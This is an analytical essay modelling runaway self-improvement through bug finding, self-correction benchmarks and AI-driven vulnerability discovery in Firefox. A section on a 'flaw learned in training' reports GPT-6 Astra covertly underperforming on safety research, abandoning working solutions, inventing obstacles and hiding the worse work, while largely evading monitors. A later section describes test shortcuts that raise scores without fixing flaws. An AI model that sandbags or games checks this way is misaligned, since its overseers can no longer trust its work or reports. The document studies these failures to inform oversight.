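The runaway argument needs a supply of improvements that does not run out, such as better designs or flaws in newly written code. Yamada's *Software Reliability Modeling Research and Its Brief History in My Career* describes a suitable model, proposed by P. B. Moranda. The model does not specify how many defects remain. Each find lowers the discovery rate by the same percentage, multiplying it by e^(−θ) as in Musa and Okumoto's model.

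Now suppose each repair also multiplies the finder's ability by e^γ. For small values, γ = 0.03 means about 3 percent better, with each gain building on the last. The discovery rate becomes

dn/dt = λ0·e^((γ − θ)n)

In this compounding model, discovery slows if γ is less than θ, holds steady if they are equal, and accelerates without limit if γ is greater. With a starting rate of one find an hour and θ = 0.02, a γ of 0.01 means the discovery rate halves every 69 finds, instead of every 35 without feedback. If γ is 0.03, the rate doubles every 69 finds. In that case, the first 69 finds take 50 hours, the next 69 take 25, and each later batch of 69 takes half as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds 100 hours, so the equation implies infinitely many finds by then, which mathematicians call a *finite-time blow-up*.

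The threshold θ depends on the program. Brady and colleagues found that the failure rate of many large programs falls as k/t, in which case θ is 1/k. With k = 100, a repair would need to improve the finder by only a little over 1 percent. In the meeting-scheduling program, each defect took 100 times as long to find as the one before, so θ was 4.6. The leap-day repair doubled the finder's speed, so γ was about 0.7, far below the threshold.

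The result also depends on the assumption that gains compound. Suppose each repair instead adds 5 percent of the finder's original ability, as in the fixed-stock model, while θ remains 0.02. The discovery rate is then λ0(1 + γn)e^(−θn). It rises from 1 find an hour to 1.37 at the 30th find, then falls to 0.81 by the 100th and 0.20 by the 200th. Difficulty grows exponentially while the finder's ability grows only linearly, so the discovery rate eventually falls however large γ is.

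A limit on the finder's ability has the same effect. If repairs can make the finder at most 100 times as good as originally, then when θ is 0.02 they can offset the rise in difficulty over about the first 230 finds. After that, the finder must discover bugs more slowly than it did at the start.

The slowdown is less severe under Duane's power law. With an exponent of 0.5, the number of finds grows as the square root of effort, so the discovery rate is proportional to 1/n. Suppose the finder's ability grows as n^s, meaning that doubling the number of repairs multiplies its ability by 2^s. Then

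dn/dt = c·n^(s−1)

where c is a constant. Discovery accelerates if s is greater than 1, but a finite-time blow-up requires s to be greater than 2. The table starts at the 100th find, with discovery at one find an hour.

| s | Hours from 100 to 200 finds | From 200 to 400 | From 400 to 800 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 600 | 2,400 | Discovery slows |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 | Steady discovery |
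| 1.5 | 83 | 117 | 166 | Accelerates without blowing up |
| 2 | 69 | 69 | 69 | Exponential growth |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | Blows up after 100 hours |

When s is between 1 and 2, the search finds more each hour than in the hour before, but each doubling of the total takes longer than the last. Its returns accelerate in the ordinary sense but don't meet economists' stricter criterion, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise.

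For any Duane exponent β below 1, discovery accelerates only if s exceeds 1/β − 1, and blows up only if s exceeds 1/β. In the bug bounty programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, β was about 0.6. If finders' ability grew with the number of repairs, discovery there would accelerate once s passed 0.67 and blow up once it passed 1.67.

### What the thresholds assume

All three models assume that programmers make each repair immediately and without adding defects, that the finder gets the same testing time or computing every hour, and that every repair improves the finder by the same rule. Each model also makes other assumptions that the others don't share.

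| Model | Discovery accelerates if | Blows up if | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock | γa > 1, until n = (a − 1/γ)/2 | Never | Defects are equally easy to find; each repair adds the same amount of ability |
| Compounding | γ > θ | γ > θ | The supply is endless; difficulty and ability both change by a fixed percentage per find |
| Power law | s > 1 | s > 2 | The supply is endless; Duane's law with exponent 0.5 describes the finder without feedback; ability keeps growing as n^s |

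The assumption that every repair improves the finder is especially doubtful. Most defects in a large system don't affect its ability to find defects, so γ is an average over a few repairs that help the finder and many that don't. If only one repair in ten helps and θ is 0.02, each helpful repair must improve the finder by more than 22 percent to keep discovery from slowing. A repair that damages the finder lowers γ.

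Gains are also unlikely to stay constant if some of the finder's own flaws are harder to debug than others. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program improved a lot on its first pass and much less on later ones. In a self-repairing AI, γ could likewise start well above θ and fall below it once the AI had made the most useful repairs. An AI that invents new search methods might keep γ high for longer, since it could do more than remove faults from its current method.

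### Faster finders and finders with more reach

So far, a better finder has meant one that finds every defect faster by the same factor. In the program with 1,110 defects, discovery is down to 0.10 finds a week at week 500. A finder 100 times as fast would immediately raise this to about 10 a week, but it would also deplete the remaining defects 100 times sooner, so the discovery rate would halve in a little over a year instead of about 120 years. Within ten years it would have found nearly all of the 950 remaining defects. The faster finder does the same search in less time, so the number of finds for a given amount of the old finder's work does not change.

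A finder with more reach improves most on the defects the old one rarely found. Suppose a new tool finds easy and middle defects no faster than the old one but finds hard ones 100 times as fast. At week 500 it also finds about 10 a week, because almost all the remaining defects are hard. So we can't tell from a jump in discoveries in old, well-tested code whether a finder has more speed or more reach.

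The difference appears in fresh code. The uniformly faster finder would start by finding defects at a rate of 1,110 a week, but its rate would drop below 50 a week after one week as it ran out of easy ones. The finder with more reach would start at only 21 a week and still be finding about 11 a week after five weeks. Its search slows much less because hard defects are no longer so much harder for it to find than the rest.

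Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, made a similar comparison for security vulnerabilities. They described discovery in week t as

R = C·t^(−α)

Here C is the starting rate and α measures how steeply discovery slows. They interpreted a small α as a sign of a "creative" tester who can still find new vulnerabilities once the easy ones are gone. Their four scenarios were a simple fuzzer, a group of human bounty hunters, an AI ten times as fast as those humans, and an AI with the same starting rate as the humans but an α one-tenth as large. The table uses their formula, with α = 2 for the fuzzer (their range was 2 to 4) and each week of the faster AI's searching counted as ten weeks of human searching.

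| Searcher | α | Finds in week 1 | In week 52 | In week 520 | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 2 | 86 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 85 |
| Human bounty hunters | 0.4 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 420 |
| AI, ten times faster | 0.4 | 24 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1,660 |
| AI, smaller α | 0.04 | 6 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 2,520 |

The faster AI finds only about four times as many vulnerabilities as the humans, because it reaches the harder ones sooner. After about 46 weeks, the more creative AI finds more per week than the faster one. The fuzzer starts far ahead but finds almost everything it ever will within a few months, as happens whenever α is greater than 1. None of the four gets accelerating returns, because Lohn and Jackson held each searcher's ability fixed.

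They concluded that speed matters more when developers want to find as many vulnerabilities as possible before release, while creativity matters more in a long search. They warned that a more creative finder could do harm by continually adding to the vulnerabilities that defenders must manage. This depends on a practically endless supply of vulnerabilities, which they acknowledged could not last. In a small program with 200 vulnerabilities, the creative AI would run out within the first year.

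Reach also lowers the threshold for acceleration. If the finder's ability grows as n^s, where n is the number of repairs, discovery accelerates when s exceeds α/(1 − α). That threshold is 0.67 for the bounty hunters (α = 0.4) but only 0.04 for the more creative AI (α = 0.04). Doubling the number of repairs would need to improve the finder by about 59 percent in the first case and only about 3 percent in the second. A self-repairing AI would therefore gain more from a repair that helped it notice unfamiliar kinds of defect than from one that made it run a little faster.

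Repairs could also let the finder detect defects it previously could not. Suppose each repair makes g such defects detectable on average. After n repairs, the finder can detect a − n + gn defects, so the discovery rate is b(a + (g − 1)n). If g is less than 1, discovery slows and the search ends after a/(1 − g) finds. If g is greater than 1, discovery grows exponentially until no hidden defects remain. With b = 0.01 per hour and g = 1.2, for example, the discovery rate doubles about every 350 hours.

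The arithmetic is the same as for repairs that introduce p new defects. An AI that finds more defects after every repair might be uncovering old ones or adding new ones, and the count would be the same either way. Telling them apart would require checking when each defect entered the code.

### How long each round takes

In the equations above, every repair improves the search immediately. In practice, the developers or the AI have to make the repair, test it and deploy the improved finder. For a trained network, this may require another round of training. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such delays rule out a blow-up unless they shrink towards zero quickly enough.

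If every round takes a day, only a finite number of rounds can happen in a year, and each adds a finite amount, so the total gain can be enormous but not infinite. Shortening the rounds may not be enough to change this. If they take 1 day, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time still grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit into any fixed period. But if the first round takes a day and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two days, and even a fixed gain per round adds up to an infinite total in that time.

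In the compounding model with γ = 0.03 and θ = 0.02, updating the finder daily instead of immediately greatly slows growth. With immediate feedback, the search finds 322 defects in four days, and the total goes to infinity four hours later. If the finder benefits from its repairs only at the end of each day, while the remaining defects get harder to find throughout, it finds 104 defects in the first four days, 43 on the fifth and 239 on the tenth. The number found each day eventually grows by about 50 percent a day, because the daily growth factor approaches γ/θ = 1.5. Returns still accelerate strongly, but the growth is exponential, so the total stays finite.

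Rounds might also get longer. Yamada describes a model in which later defects are more complex and take longer to repair. If each repair takes 1 percent longer than the one before, the 500th takes more than 140 times as long as the first. A better finder can't shorten repair time unless it is also better at repairs.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. An AI might revise its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, in seconds. But revising only the scaffold would probably soon stop helping, while better pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, takes months. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would still raise capability by a fixed percentage once rounds are as short as they can get. In that case, growth might start exponential, driven by human research alone, and become faster than exponential as AI shortens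 the rounds. It might then settle into exponential growth much faster than at the start, and finally level off near a limit on capability. Even without a blow-up, this process could be fast and dangerous, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year.

Ord also points out that some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. The average time between failures, for example, becomes infinite when a program's last defect is gone. A chart of this measure could appear to show an explosion at the end of a search, even though the rate of finding defects was falling to zero.

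Ord argues that measurements over a limited period cannot prove or rule out a coming explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth. For example, in the models with θ = 0.02, two searches both start at one find an hour. Each repair adds 5 percent of the original ability in the first search and multiplies ability by about 1.03 in the second. After 20 finds, the first is running at 1.34 finds an hour and the second at 1.22. The first soon begins to slow while the second keeps accelerating, so anyone comparing them after 20 finds would expect the wrong one to run away.

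## Whether an AI can find its own errors

An AI that checks its own work may overlook a mistake for the same reason that it made it. The previous section's models leave this out, because in them the time it takes to find a defect does not depend on who wrote the code. Suppose an AI believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year. It writes a calendar program that gives 2100 a 29 February, and the rule still looks right when it rereads the program. If it writes a test for 2100, it will make the test require the extra day too. A reviewer who knows the full rule would quickly see the mistake.

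### Programs that fail together

Engineers found that different programmers can make the same mistakes when they tried to make software safer by having several people write the same program. In *N-version programming*, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The method dates from 1978 and was long too expensive for most uses. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because AI has made programs cheap to write.

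Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why failures are rarely independent, even if the programmers never speak to each other. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

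The first term is the answer for independent failures. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

For example, suppose that half of all programmers mishandle the same 1 percent of inputs and everyone handles the rest correctly. A program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but here they both fail on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as many. A majority vote among three programs fails on 0.5 percent of inputs, the same as a single program. If more than half of the programmers mishandled the hard inputs, the vote would fail more often than a single program.

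The same arithmetic applies when one program checks another. In this example, the second program also fails in half of the cases where the first one does. Comparing their answers would still expose the error if they were wrong in different ways, but programs that can only answer yes or no always give the same wrong answer when both fail.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program read simulated radar signals and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Every program was right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed.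 Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Even if each program had failed on 1 percent of inputs, the chance of this happening in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000 if the failures were independent. The students had worked separately, but they named similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

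Debugging several versions of a program makes each one more reliable, but it may also make them less diverse, so that their remaining failures overlap more. If every version goes through the same tests, for instance, the defects that survive will be those the tests can't reveal. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

Copies of a single language model have even more in common than students do. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 got 76.7 percent of school mathematics problems right with one answer per problem, and 88.2 percent when the most common of nine answers counted. If its errors on repeated answers had been independent, the most common answer would have been right at least 96 percent of the time. Evidently some problems were hard for the model every time,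 as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

### Correcting a first answer

In early experiments, self-repair worked best when something other than the model showed that its answer was wrong. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models run their code, explain it and decide whether it was correct. In one example, the task was to find customers who had some orders "On Road" and others "Shipped". The model's first database query found customers with either status. Its second looked for a single order with both, which is impossible, and returned an empty table. Its third correctly looked for customers who appeared in both lists. Self-debugging raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percent on database queries like this one, for which the model had no tests, and by as much as 12 percent on other coding tasks, for which it had them.

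A model can also discard a failed program and write a new one, so *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairs with an equal number of fresh attempts. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, it solved 5 percent more problems than with fresh attempts alone. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs on each, it solved 3 percent fewer. It was weak at working out what had gone wrong. When it used its own explanations of the bugs, 33.3 percent of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6 percent when a human programmer explained them.

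Self-correction without outside evidence can make a model's answers worse. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 got 95.5 percent of a sample of mathematics problems right at first, but only 89.0 percent after reviewing its answers twice. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was correct, so that the model could not replace it with a wrong one, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent.

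An accurate system has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. If a is the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the review repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then the review helps only if

(1 − a)f > ah

At 95.5 percent accuracy, a system gives about 21 right answers for every wrong one. A self-review that corrected half of the errors would still lower accuracy if it changed more than 2.4 percent of the right answers to wrong ones. As a system improves, its self-review therefore has to raise fewer false alarms to remain useful.

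Repeated debugging attempts also achieve less and less. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) gave 18 models short Python problems, with one attempt and five rounds of debugging per problem. Most models lost 60 to 80 percent of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. For one version of GPT-3.5, each attempt was about a quarter as effective as the one before.

Some of this decline was inevitable, because the early attempts solved the easier problems. But the models also got stuck on approaches that weren't working. Adnan and Kuhn tried clearing the conversation partway through and giving the model the original problem again, with no extra attempts. They tested two restart times, and each of the nine models they reported did better with at least one of them. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 improved from 72.6 to 82.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet,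 the strongest model, solved everything in about two attempts, which was too few for its debugging to decline.

### Does it matter whose error it is?

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own answer to test whether models treat their own mistakes differently. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 = 3 but let the same statement stand when it appeared in its own answer. Across 14 open-source models not trained to reason at length, the average "blind spot" was 64.5 percent, meaning that the models corrected errors in their own answers only a little over a third as often as errors in the user's message.

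Much of this blind spot was habit, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent. Training on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced it by 76 percent. Tsui traced the habit to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Newer models that train on such material are therefore trained on much more self-correction.

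But planted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui took real errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They probably lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the rest.

Training a model to correct itself makes it better at finding its own errors, which is the kind of repair the runaway argument requires. The gain is limited, though. Once the model catches every error in its own work that it would recognise in someone else's, the blind spot is gone, and removing it doesn't help the model find errors it can't recognise in anyone's work.

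### Defects that surface months later

Newer coding agents can usually repair a bug once somebody has described it. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also notice defects as they introduce them. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of changes to 35 open-source projects. In each pair, a developer's first change completed a task but introduced a defect, and a later change repaired it. Half of the repairs came at least 88 days after the defect was introduced.

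One pair comes from Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. A developer made it recognise separate Python installations by a standard marker file, and reviewers approved the change. But the package manager conda doesn't create that file, so Pytest started picking up test files from installed packages, which users reported 23 days later.

For each pair, the agent received the project as it was before the first change and a description of the original task, with no mention of the defect. Patel and colleagues then ran the tests from both changes on its code. On average, the 11 models completed the task in 60.7 percent of cases, but in only 14.8 percent without the defect. About three-quarters of their successful solutions thus had the developer's defect, at least in part. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing the task without the defect in 24.5 percent of cases. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed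 the most tasks, 92.0 percent, but only 20.8 percent without the defect.

The agents could have repaired most of these defects if they had noticed them. When five of the models received a description of the defect, they repaired it in 91.2 percent of cases, whereas they had completed the original task without the defect in 19.9 percent. This comparison is slightly unfair, since the lower figure counts only cases in which the models both completed the task and avoided the defect. But even when Patel and colleagues ignored the original task, the five models passed only 27.6 percent of the tests for the defect on average.

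All 11 models missed one defect that took a single line to repair. The task changed the order of two steps in a Python library, which made the library read the same items twice. Users often supplied the items through a generator, which Python can read only once, so the second reading found nothing. This one case is weak evidence that the models share a blind spot, because success rates were so low that 11 models with independent errors would all fail on about a sixth of the tasks. Stronger evidence is that the agents often made the same mistake as the human developer, although the task descriptions, which were based on the developer's change, may have led them to it.

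Patel and colleagues also told three models to consider edge cases that the task didn't mention, had them review their finished code, or did both. The table gives the share of tasks completed without the later defect, with the share completed at all in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to consider edge cases | Review afterwards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% (84%) | 32% (83%) | 24% (70%) | 33% (70%) |
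| Claude Opus 5 | 25% (78%) | 33% (75%) | 36% (68%) | 36% (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% (60%) | 14% (45%) | 18% (57%) | 14% (42%) |

Simply telling the two stronger models to consider edge cases prevented many defects with little downside. Having them review their finished code also helped, but it broke a lot of work that had been correct, as expected from the arithmetic of self-review. In one task, the edge-case instruction led Opus 5 to anticipate the later repair, but the model also tidied up other code and so failed the original task.

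Foresight-SWE counts only the defects that people eventually found. An agent that avoided the developer's mistake may have made another that nobody tested for.

### Searching without a bug report

The agents in Foresight-SWE were busy with another task, but agents also miss most bugs when their only task is to look for them. *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng et al., 2026) told agents which files to review and asked them to repair any bugs there. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, repaired all the recorded bugs in 20.0 percent of tasks. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma et al., 2026) gave agents whole projects and no hints. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repaired 4.7 percent of the benchmark's 4,068 bugs across 100 projects.

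All three benchmarks included a comparison in which agents received a description of the bug, though Active-SWE and SWE-sweep used only a subset of their tasks. The benchmarks measure different things, so their percentages are comparable only within each row.

| Benchmark | What the agent knew | Success without a description | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight-SWE, five models | A different task to complete | 19.9% | 91.2% |
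| Active-SWE, Claude Opus 4.8 | Which files to review | 26.0% | 59.0% |
| SWE-sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 4.8% | 75.3% |

Knowing where the bugs were helped Sol much less than knowing what was wrong. In the SWE-sweep comparison, listing the files that needed repair raised its success rate from 4.8 to 11.0 percent, and listing the exact lines raised it to 19.2 percent. Even with a separate run for each bug and the right lines marked, Sol repaired only 39.2 percent of the bugs. In ordinary runs, it often opened or edited the right file without fixing the bug.

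Repeated searches mostly found the same bugs. On the five projects with the most bugs, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired 1.6 percent of the bugs in its first run, and ten separate runs together repaired 4.1 percent. If each run had an independent 1.6 percent chance of repairing each bug, ten runs would have repaired about 15 percent. When each run continued from the previous one's code, the total after ten was 3.5 percent, nearly half of it from the first run. Agents also undid some of their own repairs. In tests of four models, 28 repairs that worked partway through a run had stopped working by the end.

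Dividing the search into smaller parts may help. Li and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 search two projects, each with ten recorded bugs. It repaired none when it reviewed a whole project at once, but it repaired two bugs in one project and one in the other when it reviewed two files at a time. That is too few bugs to show how much the method would help in general.

These scores understate what agents can find, because an agent gets no credit for repairing a real bug that nobody had reported. People were also slow to find the recorded bugs. In SWE-sweep, the faulty lines had typically gone unchanged for 481 days when the agents' version of the code was current, and developers took another 293 days to repair them. None of the three benchmarks tested GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, the newer models in ExeWorldBench.

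People wrote most or all of the code in SWE-sweep, so agents can't have missed so many of its bugs because they were checking their own work. The larger difficulty, in their own code and in other people's, is noticing that something is wrong when nobody has told them.

### Knowing that something is wrong

An *oracle* is any means of telling that a behaviour is wrong. A crash is the easiest kind to use, because almost nobody wants a program to crash, so a fuzzer can look for crashes without any information about what the program is for. A test takes more effort, since somebody has to work out the right answer first. For a wrong goal or a poor judgement, there may be no answer to check against. If an AI advises a company to close a factory, for example, the company may not learn for years whether the advice was good, and even then other events may explain the result.

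The oracle, the check that decides whether a program's behaviour is wrong, limits what a faster search can achieve. If a finder triggers a defect λ times an hour and the oracle recognises the failure with probability q, the detection rate is λq. More computing power raises λ but not q, so if q is zero, a finder can trigger the defect a thousand times an hour and never detect it.

Many ordinary bugs silently produce wrong results. In SWE-sweep, 41.3 percent of bugs directly made the program produce a wrong result, while 22.3 percent caused it to fail while running or to misuse resources such as memory. Lieret and colleagues note that benchmarks for finding security bugs mostly concern failures such as crashes, which are wrong whatever the program is for. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well an AI would notice that it had misunderstood a task. In Foresight-SWE,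 agents completed the task without the later defect in 18.5 percent of cases where the defect raised an error and in 12.5 percent of cases where it silently gave a wrong result.

The software around an AI model can also hide failures. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 faults from 40 projects for building and running AI agents. Poor error handling and sparse logs often obscured the cause. For instance, when a system failed to renew an expired login, the problem could show up only as a failed request elsewhere. A self-repairing AI that improved its own logs might expose many other defects at once, so this repair could speed up its search for errors more than most other repairs would.

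An AI can write its own tests, but they may contain its misunderstandings. Li and colleagues asked models to support their repairs with tests that failed on the old code and passed on the new. In 75 percent of tasks, Opus 4.8 had such a test for every bug it claimed to have repaired, according to a second AI model that matched tests to bugs. But these tests show only that the behaviour changed, not that the old behaviour was wrong. For example, an AI that believes 2100 is a leap year could "repair" a correct calendar program and write a test that seems to confirm the repair.

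A test can sometimes detect an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Tsui compared how models handled the same error in two places, and the difference revealed a flaw regardless of what the ideal success rate was. Such comparisons can reveal faults in judgement as well as in code, but somebody has to think of the right one.

### A flaw learned in training

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI investigated a flaw in its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and making up obstacles when it was helping with safety research. OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research, without disclosing that it was doing worse work, and about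 16 percent when they were presented as capability work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. No single failure stood out, because the model failed on most items either way. A tester would need about 500 independent items of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10 and 16 percent by the usual statistical standard. Examining one piece of work more closely might not help unless the model had left some sign of what it was doing.

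OpenAI found the flaw but still did not know how to repair it. The flaw was in the model's learned behaviour, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and it was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. For some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. Making the model try harder on every task might therefore be the wrong repair. If the model refused openly, people would at least know that the work had not been done.

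A flaw like this could be especially damaging in a self-debugging AI, because looking for flaws in AI models is a large part of safety research. If the AI did that work badly without anyone noticing, it would be bad at finding its own flaws while its other abilities kept improving.

### Better scores, same flaw

Suppose an AI keeps changing itself and accepts any change that raises its score on a set of tests, as some self-modifying agents do. If it has 100 flaws and the tests can detect 60 of them, it can reach a perfect score with 40 flaws left. After that, it can't use the tests to determine whether a further change is an improvement.

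The score can also rise without the AI fixing any flaw. Suppose the programs it writes fail on empty files, and one test uses an empty file. The AI could pass that test by learning to handle empty files, or by learning to give the expected answer whenever it sees the test's file name. If it is five times as likely to find the shortcut first, the flaw will survive about five times out of six, and the test will no longer reveal it.

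Even without shortcuts, tests let many defects through. A loop that used only Foresight-SWE's tests for the original tasks would have accepted every successful solution, though three-quarters of them still had the later defect. Adnan and Kuhn mention that scores on the Python problems they used fell by about 20 to 30 percent across various models when researchers added stricter tests.

The same thing can happen with flaws in judgement. Suppose a monitor catches one in five cases of covert underperformance, and developers train the model until the monitor reports none. They still can't tell from the monitor's reports whether the model has learned to work honestly or to underperform only in ways that the monitor misses.

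Developers can tell more reliably whether changes are real improvements if they keep some tests, such as new pairs of matched tasks, out of the self-debugging loop. If scores inside and outside the loop rise together, the improvements are probably real. But if developers repeatedly use the outside tests to choose which version to keep, those tests become part of the loop, and flaws that the tests can't detect will survive.

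## What happened when better finders searched old code

In 2026, AI models became much better at finding security bugs, and developers used them to search programs that people had been testing for decades. The programs changed far less than the models did, so the results show how a better finder affects the discovery rate. They test only part of the runaway argument, because developers fixed bugs in browsers and other software, not in the AI models, which got better because their makers trained new ones.

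Security bugs are unusually well documented. Vendors usually give each one a number, a date and a severity, and they often name the person who found it. But they rarely publish how much effort went into the search, so it is hard to tell whether a finder who found more bugs was more skilled or searched more.

### Searches before the new models

The earlier studies by Ozment and Schechter and by Rescorla disagreed about whether old code runs out of vulnerabilities. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found that fuzzing with twice as many machines finds the same vulnerabilities in half the time, but each additional vulnerability found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. If one more took twice the machines, five more would take 32 times as many. In Musa and Okumoto's formula, the number of finds likewise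 grows with the logarithm of effort.

People run into a similar limit, but a different person can often get past it. In the bug bounty programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch. Only about one in 70 researchers who found a first bug in a programme went on to find a tenth there. Across all programmes, the figure was about one in 11, because researchers could move to code they had not searched. Doubling the number of researchers in a programme multiplied its finds by about 2.1, which Maillart and colleagues attribute to differences in researchers' skills and ways of thinking.

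Part of the decline came from researchers choosing to leave for newer programmes. Companies paid more for later bugs, but not enough to make up for the lower chance of finding one. Each new launch reduced reports to the existing programmes by roughly one or two that month.

If AI models resemble bounty hunters, each new model should find a burst of bugs in old code and then slow down. Running the same model for longer should help much less than switching to a new one.

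### Firefox in April 2026

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives the monthly average for 2025 as 21.5, so April's total was almost twenty times as high. Most of the increase came from a system Mozilla built to search its code with AI models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

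| How the bugs were found | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mozilla's AI system with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| The same system with Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system with other models | about 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The bottom two rows add up to about 78 bugs, more than three times the average monthly total for 2025. So discoveries made without Mozilla's AI system also rose, although some of the outside researchers may have used AI too.

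The new finder seems to have worked faster than Mozilla's older methods and found bugs they would have missed. A search yields less per unit of effort as it goes on, so the older methods would have needed at least twenty times as much effort to find as many bugs in a month, and even then they might have missed some. One bug had been in the browser for 20 years and another for 15. Fuzzers had failed for years to find a mistake in the handling of tables that a very small test page could trigger.

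Mozilla rated 180 of these 271 late finds as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The ratings describe what a bug might allow, since Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could really use it. One high-severity bug is rarely enough to take over the browser.

Mozilla's monthly chart ends in April, so it doesn't show whether the burst faded. Counting the entries in Mozilla's security advisories wouldn't show this either, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself. Three entries for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs. The advisories for Firefox 152 in June (Mozilla, 2026) and Firefox 153 in July each list several high-severity bugs from outside researchers. People were evidently still finding serious bugs that summer, but the advisories don't show how many Mozilla was finding itself.

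### A better model or a better search?

In February, Anthropic had sent Mozilla 22 security bugs found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla changed much besides the model before the count reached 271, so the twelvefold increase may not be due to the model alone.

In earlier experiments, Mozilla had models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read risky code and point out possible flaws, but they raised too many false alarms for Mozilla to use them on a large scale. Mozilla's new system gives the model an oracle by letting it write and run tests, so it can discard suspicions it can't reproduce. Mozilla built the system after receiving bugs that Anthropic had found, and first tried it with Opus 4.6, which found what Mozilla called an impressive number of new vulnerabilities. Mozilla then ran many searches in parallel, each on a single file, and connected them to its process for removing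 duplicates and assigning repairs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla only had to swap it into its existing system. Mozilla says each better model improved the whole system, from finding possible bugs to demonstrating them and explaining their effects. This is good evidence that the model mattered, but it doesn't show how much. Mozilla has not published how much computing each model used, and Opus 4.6 had searched the code first, so Mythos Preview had fewer easy bugs left to find. A fair comparison would run both models in the same system, on the same version of Firefox, with the same amount of computing.

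The return on a search also depends on whether the budget includes reviewing the findings. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes the company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business program. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would take $128,000 of engineers' time to review. That is about 9 cents per finding for the search and $36 for the review. A finder that produced twice as many findings for the same computing bill would look twice as good if the budget covered only computing, but hardly any better if it also covered review, unless a larger share of its findings were real.

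### Companies with and without access

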